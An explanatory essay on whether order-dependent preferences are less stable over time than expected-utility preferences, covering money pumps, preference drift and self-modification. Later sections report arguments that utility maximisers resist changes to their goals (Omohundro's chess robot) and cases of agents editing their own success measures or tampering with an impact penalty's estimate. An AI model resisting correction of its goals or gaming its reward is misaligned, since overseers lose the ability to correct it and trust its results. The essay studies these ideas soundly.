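# Are order-dependent preferences less stable over time than utility-based preferences?

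## What order-dependent preferences are, and what it means for them to be unstable

An agent has order-dependent preferences when the option it ends up with depends on the order in which it receives the same options. Most of decision theory, which studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices, concerns agents whose preferences can be represented by a utility function. This function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. Such an agent makes the same choice from the same options whatever order they arrive in. People disagree about whether order-dependent preferences are also less stable over time, so that an agent with them will come to want different things as its circumstances vary. They disagree partly because they use the word "unstable" for several different things.

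The simplest order-dependent agent has cyclic preferences over three options. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of someone choosing between cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar (A, B and C). She cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between A and C, and she prefers C because it is sweeter. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

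Suppose a waiter brings the cups one at a time, and she keeps whichever of two cups she prefers and sends the other back. If A and B come first, she keeps A, then swaps it for C. If B and C come first, she keeps B, then swaps it for A. If C and A come first, she keeps C, then swaps it for B. In all six possible orders, she drinks the cup that came last. Someone who preferred A to both the others, and B to C, would drink A in all six.

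### The axioms, and what their theorem covers

A preference relation compares options in pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) takes weak preference as the basic notion, where A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as desirable as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them (A ~ B) if both hold. If neither holds, the agent has no preference between them and is not indifferent either.

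Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. Many economists instead identify preference with choice behaviour, so on their view an agent can never lack a preference, because it always chooses something. The judgement view suits questions about stability better. If the coffee drinker takes C on Monday and A on Tuesday because the waiter changed the order, we can say on this view that the same three judgements lay behind both choices.

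John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) extended the relation to gambles. Write pA + (1 − p)B for a gamble that yields A with probability p and otherwise B. Their theorem rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

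Demski puts independence in plain words: swapping a part of a gamble for something at least as good cannot make the gamble worse.

With finitely many options, a utility function can represent any complete and transitive preferences, but only the order of its numbers is meaningful, not their averages. For example, an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 reverses that comparison without changing the ranking of the options. Preferences over gambles determine the relative distances between the numbers. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. We can then choose only the zero point and the unit of the scale. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is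 1, Bangkok must be 3/4, and if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's u multiplied by its probability. An agent with such preferences is an expected-utility maximiser.

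The result concerns preferences at one time, and its axioms do not constrain how preferences change. An agent could rank A above B above C today and C above B above A tomorrow, for no reason, and have a valid utility function on each day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats change of preference as a separate subject with its own models. A representation theorem also does not establish that the numbers describe anything in the agent's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cautions that the utility function from a related theorem by Leonard Savage may be quite disconnected from what the agent actually desires.

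### When a broken axiom makes order matter

Gustafsson's example of incomplete preferences is an agent that cannot compare an apple with an orange. This differs from indifference because making one option slightly worse need not lead the agent to prefer the other. The agent prefers a sound apple to a bruised one, but has no preference between either apple and the orange. Whether order affects its choice depends on what it does when it has no preference. If it keeps what it holds until it meets something it strictly prefers, it ends with the orange when the orange comes first and with the sound apple when either apple comes first. Four of the six possible orders therefore lead to the sound apple and two to the orange. If the agent instead filled every gap in its preferences by a fixed rule, such as taking fruit in alphabetical order, its choices would not depend on order and would look exactly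 like those of an agent with complete preferences.

A cycle breaks transitivity, and it makes order matter whenever the agent compares options two at a time. If all three cups arrive together, each is worse than some other, so there is no best cup and the agent needs a further rule to choose. Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. For example, a drinker may face a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. She may be indifferent between every pair of neighbours and still clearly prefer the first cup to the thousandth. Order matters here only if she accepts swaps between cups she regards as equally good, because a series of such swaps can then take her from the first cup to the thousandth.

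Independence is the least obvious case. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a version of a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. An urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. One gamble pays £1,000 on green or blue, and another pays £1,200 on green alone. Both pay nothing on red. Many people choose the £1,200 gamble, since a 19% chance of winning is hardly worse than 20%. If both gambles also pay £1,000 on red, many people switch to the first gamble, which now guarantees £1,000.

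Within each pair, the two gambles pay the same on red, so under the independence axiom the size of that payment should not affect the choice. No utility function fits both choices because, with u(£0) set at 0, the original choice requires 0.19 × u(£1,200) to exceed 0.20 × u(£1,000), and the later choice requires the reverse.

An agent with these preferences need not show order dependence while the gambles stay unresolved, because it may still rank all of them from best to worst. Order starts to matter when a chance event falls between two offers. Suppose the agent would also take £1,000 for certain over a 95% chance of £1,200. Before the draw, it swaps the £1,000 gamble for the £1,200 gamble. It then learns that the ball is not red. Of the 20 balls that remain possible, 19 are green, so its new gamble has a 95% chance of paying £1,200, while its old one would now pay £1,000 for certain. The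 agent now wants its old gamble back, though it has learned nothing about how much it likes money.

### Three trades at a penny each

Most of the case against such preferences rests on the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had not traded. In Schwarz's basic example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with C and pays 1p to swap C for B, another 1p to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again but is 3p poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

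An agent that knows the whole scheme in advance can do better by reasoning backwards from the last offer. It foresees that it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with C and a loss of 3p. It prefers B with a loss of 1p, so it makes only the first trade, paying 1p for B, which it prefers to C.

An agent that foresees its later choices can still be money-pumped. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the agent starts with A, and the trader first offers to let it keep A and stop trading for a penny. If it refuses, it may swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it may swap A for C. At the last step it would choose C over A. It foresees this, so the middle step is in effect a choice between B and C, and it would choose B. The first step is therefore in effect a choice between B and A less a penny, and the agent pays, provided it would give up a penny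 to have A rather than B. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) sets out a problem with backward reasoning that the upfront money pump avoids. Earlier pumps against agents with foresight required the agent to keep trusting its own future rationality even after it had made an irrational move. The upfront pump doesn't need that assumption because every recommended move ends the game.

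The remaining assumption is about memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, the pump requires that the options can be combined with money and that some payment is always worth making for the preferred option, whatever trades came before. An agent that remembers its earlier trades and refuses to complete the circle violates the second condition. Stuart Armstrong's "unlosing agent" is built on that idea. Gustafsson defends a more general principle, Decision-Tree Separability, on which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, as its title suggests, is an objection to that principle.

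Armstrong, in *Money pumping*, links kinds of money pump to the axioms an agent's preferences violate. If they violate transitivity, the trades can return the agent to exactly where it started, and the trader can repeat them. If they satisfy transitivity but violate independence, the pump requires a draw, so the trader can run it only once per draw. In the urn example, he can charge for the swap before the draw and, if the ball is not red, charge again for swapping back. If the ball is red, the agent has paid for a swap that made no difference.

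Armstrong remarks that a repeatable pump runs until the agent's money is gone "or your preferences change". He thus treats a change of preference as something that ends the pump, not as one of its effects. Gustafsson stipulates that his agents do not revise their preferences while they trade, and he does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm in practice. The money pump is therefore an argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, and it gives no direct reason to expect them to change. A pump that ran for long would need them to stay the same. The losses might give the agent a motive to revise them, but that would need a separate argument.

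### Drift, order sensitivity and revision

Drift is a change over time in an agent's preferences that new information about the options does not explain. Someone who gives up fluoride toothpaste because she no longer believes that fluoride protects teeth has not drifted, since she wants healthy teeth as much as before and only her belief has changed. Someone who grows tired of her favourite mustard has drifted. The distinction is not always easy to draw. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing are all compatible with stable preferences, given changes in prices and incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives reasons to doubt that such explanations can cover every case, including the experience of losing one's childhood tastes while growing up.

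Order sensitivity is how much the final choice would have differed if the same options had come in a different order. An agent can be order-sensitive at a single moment. The coffee drinker could keep the same three preferences all her life and always be equally sensitive to the order in which the waiter offers the options.

An agent may also be disposed to revise its own preferences. It may notice a cycle in them and want to remove it, or it may have preferences about its preferences, as a smoker may prefer not to prefer smoking. The agent may go years without making a revision, and when it does make one, more than one new ranking is often possible. Suppose someone ranks mustards A, B, C and then comes to like C better than A. Both C, A, B and C, B, A fit the new preference. A revised preference may also fail to guide choice. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes a car salesman who makes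 himself like useless accessories to sell them better. When he loses his job and the dealer offers him a car with all of them fitted, he remembers how he acquired the taste and does not act on it.

An experimenter can measure drift by asking an agent about every pair of options on two dates and taking the share of pairs on which its answer is unchanged. "No preference" counts as an answer, so forming a preference where there was none counts as a change. To measure order sensitivity, the experimenter presents the options in every possible order and takes the share of orders in which the agent's final choice differs from its most common one. Options between which the agent is indifferent count as the same choice. A score of 0 means that order makes no difference. Ten options have only 45 pairs but more than 3.6 million orders, so the experimenter would have to test a sample of the orders.

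| Agent | Pairs unchanged between two dates | Order sensitivity on each date |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks A, B, C on both dates | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Ranks A, B, C, then C, B, A | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Same cycle on both dates | 3 of 3 | 2/3 |
| Cycle that reverses direction | 0 of 3 | 2/3 |
| Sound apple, bruised apple and orange, same gaps on both dates | 3 of 3 | 1/3 |

The agent that reverses its ranking has a utility function on both dates and drifts as much as the measure allows. The agent with the constant cycle has no utility function and does not drift at all, yet it has the highest order sensitivity possible with three options. These cases show that neither order sensitivity nor drift implies the other, even though both measures are crude. They count a reversal between two nearly equal options as much as one on a question of life and death, and careless answers look like drift unless the experimenter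 also repeats the questions after a short interval.

An observer who sees only final choices will mistakenly think the coffee drinker is fickle, when a different waiter has simply made the offers in a different order. Anyone who claims that order-dependent preferences drift must hold that the order of offers changes the pairwise preferences themselves. This could happen when preferences are incomplete. Some gaps can be resolved in several ways, and nothing in the agent's present attitudes decides among them. If the agent resolves such a gap by choosing, and then stands by the choice, the order in which the options arrived will have a lasting effect on the agent's preferences. Whether agents do stand by such choices is partly an empirical question.

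### Utility over whole histories

One objection is that order-dependent preferences are not distinct from utility-based ones, because every order-dependent agent maximises some utility function if outcomes are described finely enough. If each outcome is a complete history of offers and choices, we can assign utility 1 to every history in which the agent does at each point what it is disposed to do, and 0 to every other history. The agent's behaviour then maximises this function. This construction is formally valid and works for any behaviour.

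Describing the options in more detail is sometimes the right way to resolve an apparent cycle of preferences. Gustafsson discusses someone who would stay at home rather than go to Rome, and would go to Rome rather than go mountaineering, but would go mountaineering rather than stay at home. She does not want to be a coward, and staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Once the outcomes include cowardice, the cycle disappears. The philosopher John Broome holds that whenever the context of a choice affects how the agent sees an option, the description of the option should include that context.

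If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, the utility function predicts nothing, because it would have fitted equally well had the agent done the opposite. Gustafsson points out that a ban on cycles would be compatible with any sequence of choices if there were no restriction on how finely one may describe outcomes. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, credits Broome himself with the warning that redescription can make the requirements of rationality vacuous.

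Schwarz, who wants a theory in which agents may care about anything, is less troubled. He replies that many respectable theories are untestable in isolation but become testable when combined with background knowledge, such as the safe assumption that players in the world chess tournament want to win. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method finds utilities by comparing outcomes with gambles over outcomes, and he concedes that some of these gambles cannot exist once the outcomes are detailed enough. For example, if a mother cares partly about her daughter getting a treat without any coin toss, that outcome cannot be the prize in a coin toss.

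Defining utility over whole histories creates an even bigger problem for the question of stability, because such a function has every change of preference built into it from the start. Someone who prefers tea to coffee on Monday and coffee to tea on Tuesday, for no reason, maximises one unchanging function that ranks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday highest. By that standard nobody's preferences ever drift, and comparing the stability of order-dependent agents with that of expected-utility maximisers becomes pointless.

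So the outcomes need a restriction. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This depends on a prior view about what it is rational to care about, which is awkward when the rationality of order-dependent preferences is itself in question. A simpler rule is enough for measuring stability. An outcome consists of what the agent ends up with and what it has paid. Any other feature of the situation is part of the outcome only if someone can name it before seeing the choices and check for it separately. Cowardice passes that test. The order of the offers by itself is excluded, since including it would settle the question by definition. The rule is harder to apply to preferences that depend on risks already run, because an agent with such preferences openly cares about the past. Throughout, "utility function" means a function over outcomes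 restricted in this way.

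## The argument that preferences without a utility function are bound to change

A money pump costs an agent money but doesn't change its preferences. Anyone who expects order-dependent preferences to drift must therefore explain how the losses would later change them. The usual explanation is that the agent, or someone responsible for it, notices the losses and removes their cause, which can be done in more than one way. The strongest form of the argument has four premises.

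1. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility can suffer losses that bring it nothing in return.
2. If it notices this, it will change its choices or its preferences. If it does not, others will exploit it.
3. Its preferences conflict with one another, so they do not determine how to repair the conflict. Accidents decide instead, such as which offers happened to come first.
4. An expected-utility maximiser faces no such pressure, and it has a reason to keep the utility function it has.

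If all four are true, two agents could start with the same cycle, meet different traders and end up with different rankings, although neither has learned anything new about the options. An expected-utility maximiser could go through either history and still want the same things. But the argument predicts only temporary drift. Once an agent has repaired its preferences enough that a utility function represents them, it too has a reason to keep them, and the changes should stop.

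### Armstrong's near-theorem

The most direct statement of the argument is *Closest stable alternative preferences*, a post that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. He starts from a result he calls "almost a theorem", that an expected-utility maximiser is stable under self-modification. Given the chance to rewrite itself or to build a successor, it will not choose different preferences for either. He attaches these conditions:

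- The utility function is a "reasonable" one, a word he does not define.
- Other agents care only about what the agent decides, and not about how it works inside.
- No social pressure pushes the agent to turn itself into something else.
- The agent's limited memory and computing power do not affect what it wants.
- Problems of self-trust, and of acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other), do not affect it in relevant ways.

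Armstrong ends his list of exceptions with "etc.", and a comment under the post adds that an agent may knowingly accept some risk of changing its preferences when a modification promises large gains. Nobody can prove the claim as a theorem while the list of exceptions is open, but it may still be a good guide to how most such agents would behave.

Armstrong thinks the converse is somewhat stronger. An agent that is not an expected-utility maximiser is under pressure to become one, or at least "isomorphic" to one, meaning that it makes the same decisions as some expected-utility maximiser, whatever its internal workings. Money pumps create this pressure. Armstrong treats completeness as trivial and continuity as subtle, and bases his argument on transitivity and independence. But completeness is trivial only if preference is identified with choice, so on the judgement view his argument does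 not cover agents with incomplete preferences.

The pressure grows with the number of related decisions. Armstrong says that an agent that makes one decision is under no pressure, while one that makes trillions of related decisions is under a lot. A circle of trades takes several steps, which must all involve the same set of options. The coffee drinker from the earlier example loses nothing by choosing between two cups once, or by buying fruit. If she trades cups all day, the offers will eventually come in an order that leads her through the whole cycle.

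Armstrong describes two ways an ideal agent could respond. It could keep its preferences and remember its past choices, as his unlosing agent does. Or it could make a single "ultra choice" among all possible rules for what to do in every situation, which leaves no series of choices for a trader to exploit. Real agents don't have enough memory to do the first or enough foresight to do the second. Armstrong suggests that they might approximate the ultra choice, or build up a record of decisions and condense it into a compatible utility function once the record grows too long to consult. Which of these they do would depend on their meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences) and on the decisions they happen to face.

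Condensing a record of choices into a utility function is a clear case where the order of choices changes later preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker starts out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she first chooses A over B and then B over C, the function that fits her record ranks A, B, C, and from then on she will refuse to swap A for C. If she first chooses B over C and then C over A, the function ranks B, C, A.

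Armstrong also reports two early findings. Satisficers, which are agents that accept any result above some threshold, could converge to very different kinds of behaviour, with almost no constraint on which. And an agent that nearly maximises the expectation of a function u may become an expected-utility maximiser for a different function. He proves neither claim in the post, which he presents as an attempt to start a field of investigation. He wants people to ask which stable design an agent would turn into, instead of dismissing its current design because it "can never be stable". He lists limited abilities, adversaries, social pressure and evolution among the things that make decisions unstable, and several of these could also affect an agent with a utility function.

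Armstrong (2015), in *Consistent Plato*, adds a way for preferences to go wrong without a trader or a cycle. His example is an AI meant to pursue a goal while having little impact on the world. It maximises v = u − R, where u is an ordinary utility function and R is a penalty for impact. The penalty depends on a probability estimate, P, that an imagined, more powerful AI would make. Because R depends on an estimate and not just on outcomes, the agent is not quite an expected-utility maximiser. It can raise v by tampering with P to lower the penalty. If it cannot alter P, it can improve its own predictions everywhere except where they bear on the penalty, and then use its superior knowledge to get around R.

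Armstrong's remedy is to define P and the agent's own estimates as two approximations to one ideal calculation that the agent cannot alter. A change to either then counts as an improvement only if it makes the estimate of R more accurate. He calls the idea underdeveloped. It also doesn't separate agents with utility functions from agents without them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) describes a chess robot with a register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is the number in the register, the robot can stop playing and increase the number. The robot has a utility function, but it has the same flaw as Armstrong's AI because both can edit the measure of their success.

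### From losses to repair

Violating the axioms leads to losses for some axioms, but not for continuity. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the literature contains money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence but none for continuity. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, and always chooses B over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If it also prefers A minus a penny to B, it will pay a penny to escape a risk of C, whether that risk is 10% or one in a billion. That may be strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the penny buys something the agent wants. Such an agent has no utility function, but it can rank every gamble from best to worst, and the order of offers makes no difference to it. The argument therefore gives it no reason to change its preferences.

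The argument applies better to agents with cyclic preferences. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, using up time and energy, even if no trader exploits them. He argues that economic competition and natural selection act against such flaws only when a rival is already exploiting them. A system that can examine its own design would look for every possible flaw and remove them all, if doing so takes few enough resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves.

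Selection can replace inconsistent preferences with consistent ones even if no agent notices the inconsistency. *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Replicators whose reflexes form circles keep undoing their own work, so those whose reflexes move consistently in one direction leave more copies. Once consistent agents exist, they can exploit the inconsistent ones.

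A commenter on the same post shows how much this depends on the extra time that consistency takes. In the example, one agent never makes an inconsistent move and needs 1 unit of time per step, while another errs in 1% of its steps and needs 0.99 units. The faster agent's chance of completing 68 steps without an error is 0.99 to the power of 68, or just over half, so on tasks up to that length it will usually make no mistakes and win by finishing sooner. The commenter adds that the calculation changes once a consistent agent is around to exploit the errors.

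Bales doubts that the pressure is strong in practice. To money-pump an agent, a rival has to know its preferences and be able to supply the goods, and a rival that capable can usually cheat it by simpler means, such as false information. Removing cycles also takes effort that could go into, say, understanding financial markets. Many company boards decide by majority vote, although such votes are known to produce cycles. With three members, X can beat Y, Y can beat Z and Z can beat X. Boards still vote this way despite fierce competition. Bales concludes that exploitation will push agents towards expected-utility maximisation mainly in situations they meet often, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. On this view, an agent repairs a few harmful conflicts and leaves the rest of its preferences unchanged.

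Human behaviour also offers little support for the argument. *AI prediction case study 5*, which checks Omohundro's predictions against people, observes that people do not often try to become more rational and that some avoid it on principle. It quotes the Puritan John Cotton, who thought that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan. A commenter replies that one should not generalise from Cotton's belief, because it is peculiar and spread by making its holders resistant to education. That seems right about Cotton, but it does not explain why ordinary people tolerate their inconsistencies.

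### Why become more consistent and not less?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, writes in a note in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that it isn't clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform "by its own lights".

The coffee drinker paid a penny for each of three swaps because each swap was worth more than a penny to her. Someone who tells her that she has lost 3p for nothing is relying on her preference for more money and ignoring the three preferences that made the swaps worthwhile. If she is to remove a conflict between her preferences, we still need a reason why she should keep the one about money and change one of the others.

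The problem seems to spread to other preferences. Grace mentions a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If a red ball is exactly as good as either ten or fifteen blue balls, then ten blue balls seem to be as good as fifteen. With enough trades of this kind, any number of blue balls is as good as any other. A creature to which everything is equally good has as much reason to become less consistent as to become more so.

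This objection is weaker than it appears, because it relies on transitivity to conclude from the separate swaps that everything is equally good, and the creature's preferences are not transitive. When offered ten blue balls or fifteen, it takes fifteen. The coffee drinker can likewise compare what she has after three trades with what she had before. She prefers C to C less 3p and has no direct preference the other way. Making this comparison requires only some memory, and it gives her a reason to stop trading in a circle. She would not stop by making her preferences more chaotic. The objection does show that this reason comes from one more of her preferences, so an agent that never compares the end of a series of trades with its beginning, or does not care about the difference, has no reason of its own to change.

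Grace thinks there is pressure towards consistency, and she describes three sources. An agent may have an incentive to reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may have an incentive to make it more consistent, and consistent agents may do better in competition. Her main example is an assistant program that buys its user a $5-a-week gym membership, switches to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered.

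An outside observer could say that the program wanted this series of purchases, since any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. Grace replies that an agent's consistency depends on the preferences it actually has. If the program wants the user to have both money and a good membership, but weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, its preference for money over nothing gives it a reason to change. She compares two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and the other unable to agree on where to go. The cars look alike from the outside, but only the second couple is likely to drive off.

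Grace is cautious about how strong the force is. It acts only where the agent or its maker can notice a conflict, cares about it and has the means to change. People still give inconsistent answers to Allais's puzzle about gambles, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She adds that this is weak evidence about other agents, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took evolution that long, and how hard reform is depends on the machinery available.

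Grace also hypothesizes that a reformed agent will resemble the agent it came from, but with less conflict, which counts against large drift. The creature that traded between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate such as twelve, and probably won't develop an unrelated passion such as riding dolphins. If she is right, accidents may decide whether the rate is eleven or thirteen, but only within the range set by the original preferences.

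### Eight patterns of preference

Counting the possible preferences among three options shows how much accidents can decide. Suppose the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair. Each of the three preferences can go two ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. Six are rankings, because three options can be ordered in six ways. The other two are cycles, one in each direction. The table shows the result of reversing a single pair.

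| Pair that reverses | Starting from the cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) | Starting from the ranking A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ranking B, C, A | Ranking B, A, C |
| B and C | Ranking C, A, B | Ranking A, C, B |
| A and C | Ranking A, B, C | Cycle |

Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the cycle, and each of these repairs puts a different option at the top. The agent cannot easily choose between them. If it will later face all three options at once, its three possible successors would choose B, C and A, so its preferences among the successors form the same cycle as its preferences among the options. If it considers the repairs two at a time, it will adopt whichever one it considers last. This is the strongest case for the claim that the agent's preferences do not determine which repair it makes.

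The case is weaker when the preferences differ in strength. If the agent would pay 10p to have C instead of A, but only a penny for each of the other swaps, it has an obvious reason to give up one of the two weaker preferences. Chance then determines which of the two it gives up, but it still prefers C to A either way.

The table also shows how an agent can move away from the utility function it started close to, as Armstrong suggested. The cyclic agent differs from the ranking A, B, C only on A and C. If it removes the cycle by reversing its preference between A and B, its ranking becomes B, C, A, which differs from A, B, C on two pairs.

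A ranking does not protect an agent's preferences from random drift. Suppose that one of the three pairs, chosen at random, reverses at every step. No particular ranking then lasts longer than a cycle, since each reversal replaces the current pattern with a different one. A cycle always turns into a ranking, while a ranking turns into a cycle one time in three and into another ranking two times in three. Over a long period, the agent has a cycle a quarter of the time and a ranking three quarters of the time, matching their shares of the eight patterns. Someone who checked only for cycles might conclude that cycles are unstable and rankings are not, because that check would miss changes from one ranking to another.

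Suppose that the agent also cancels every reversal that would create a cycle, so it always has a ranking. At each step, it keeps its current ranking with probability 1/3 and moves to each of the two neighbouring rankings with probability 1/3. Three moves in the same direction turn A, B, C into C, B, A, and the chance of this in the first three steps is 2/27, or about 7%. So an agent's preferences can be transitive at every step and still end up reversed.

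Ten options allow about 35 trillion patterns of strict preference, of which only some 3.6 million, or roughly one in ten million, are rankings. If pairs reversed at random, an agent's preferences over ten options would almost never form a ranking. So if an agent keeps the same ranking of ten options for years, something beyond transitivity itself must be resisting or correcting the reversals.

### Why an expected-utility maximiser would keep its function

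The usual explanation for why a utility function would be stable is that the agent has an interest in keeping its goals. Let u be its present utility function and w a different one. If it keeps u, its later self will choose an action a with the highest expected u. If it switches to w, its later self will choose an action b with the highest expected w. The agent decides whether to switch while it still has u, so it compares the two actions by their expected u. No available action has a higher expected u than a, so E[u(a)] ≥ E[u(b)]. Switching can at best tie with keeping u, and it looks worse whenever b has a lower expected u than a. The same reasoning applies when a and b are whole plans.

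Omohundro argues that the chess robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. If the robot had time for 100 games a day and would split them evenly after the change, it would compare 100 games of chess with 50, because its present utility function counts only chess.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces this argument back to at least Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007 and Omohundro in 2008. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) combines it with the claim about inconsistent agents, arguing that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and that almost all of them will then protect those functions from modification. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a formal version, in which an agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases value, and so never changes its utility function.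 Hibbard showed that some optimal plan leaves the agent unmodified. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that essentially every optimal plan does, provided that the agent foresees the effects of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function.

That proviso excludes some agents that have utility functions. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, through which it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A program that scores each possible future by the function it will hold in that future has an incentive to make this replacement. It maximises a utility function before and after the change, but its goals become completely different. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, agents that learn which actions have led to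 reward, without a model of the future, also fail to meet the conditions.

There are exceptions even for agents that judge the future by their present function. Omohundro gives three:

- The function may refer to itself. An agent that values the time for which its stored function equals zero does best by changing it.
- Storing the function may be expensive, so that it pays to delete parts the agent does not expect to use.
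- The agent may gain by adding a taste for revenge and showing it to others, since a credible threat deters attack.

He credits the last of these to Carl Shulman. Armstrong's conditions rule it out, because it involves other agents caring about how the agent works inside. In his 2013 post, Omohundro adds that a poor system may accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one may give up some of its goals to avoid losing them all.

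Imperfect choice is a more general problem. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that can rewrite themselves at will and that sometimes choose an action slightly worse than the best, by at most an amount ε. The agents discount the future, so that utility one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. In the worst case, the loss from self-modification after t steps is

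min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)),

up to a constant factor. The second term is the most that an agent can ever gain from that point on. The loss grows because of the discounting. A modification that will ruin the agent's performance far in the future costs very little by today's reckoning, so it can fall within the permitted error, and the cost is large when the time comes. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the agent can gain at most 10, and by the formula it may have lost all of it after about 67 steps.

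Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function. With the same numbers, these agents' loss stays at 0.2. The growing loss is a worst-case bound, and the paper says that not every agent would do so badly. It also assumes that no human operator corrects the agent. Still, every real agent makes some errors of choice, so the argument for goal preservation gives real expected-utility maximisers a reason to keep their utility functions but doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

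The argument also does not cover changes that an agent does not choose. Omohundro expects systems to store their data redundantly and check it for errors, which would help against accidents they can foresee. But if an accident changes u to w and the agent does not notice, it will then judge by w and defend it as firmly as it would have defended u.

### Whether other agents would keep their preferences too

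The derivation requires only that an agent judge its successors by its present preferences, which an agent with cyclic preferences can do without a utility function. Bales gives the example of an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor with transitive preferences that will prefer A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the agent regards as paying for a worse outcome, because it prefers C. If the future holds only separate choices between two options, a successor will make every choice as the agent would like only if it shares the agent's preferences. The agent then has the same reason to keep its cyclic preferences as an expected-utility maximiser has to keep its utility function. Bales notes that this assumes the agent cares about outcomes and not about who brings them about.

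When trades are linked, the case for replacing the cycle depends on how many rounds of trading the agent expects, which fits Armstrong's remark about related decisions. Suppose that the agent holds C and that its successor will meet a trader who charges a penny per swap. A successor with the same cycle goes round once and ends with C less 3p. A successor with the ranking A, B, C pays for B, then for A, and stops with A less 2p. The agent prefers the cyclic successor's result, because going from A less 2p to C less 3p is the third trade in the cycle, which it would accept. After a second round, the cyclic successor has C less 6p, and the agent prefers the ranked successor's result unless it would pay 4p or more to have C instead of A.

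A third successor would do better than both. It keeps all three preferences but refuses to deal with this trader, so it ends with C and all its money. An agent that wants to avoid the pump therefore has reason to choose differently in a few dangerous situations. Since that is enough to avoid the losses, they give it no reason to change its preferences, as drift would require.

An agent that violates independence has a stronger reason to interfere with its later self. In the urn example from the previous section, the agent prefers the £1,200 gamble before the draw but knows that it will want to swap back to the £1,000 gamble if the ball is not red, so it would rather have a later self that does not swap. An expected-utility maximiser with the same information never wants its later self to choose by a different standard, other things equal. But the agent in the urn example would be as satisfied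 with a later self that kept to the plan as with one that had new preferences.

In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title term for a choice between two properties, X and X′, when an AI with either one would want to keep it. His standard example is an agent's ultimate values. Cyclic preferences would qualify in a world of separate choices but might not in a world full of traders, so whether they last depends on the agent's surroundings as well as on their structure.

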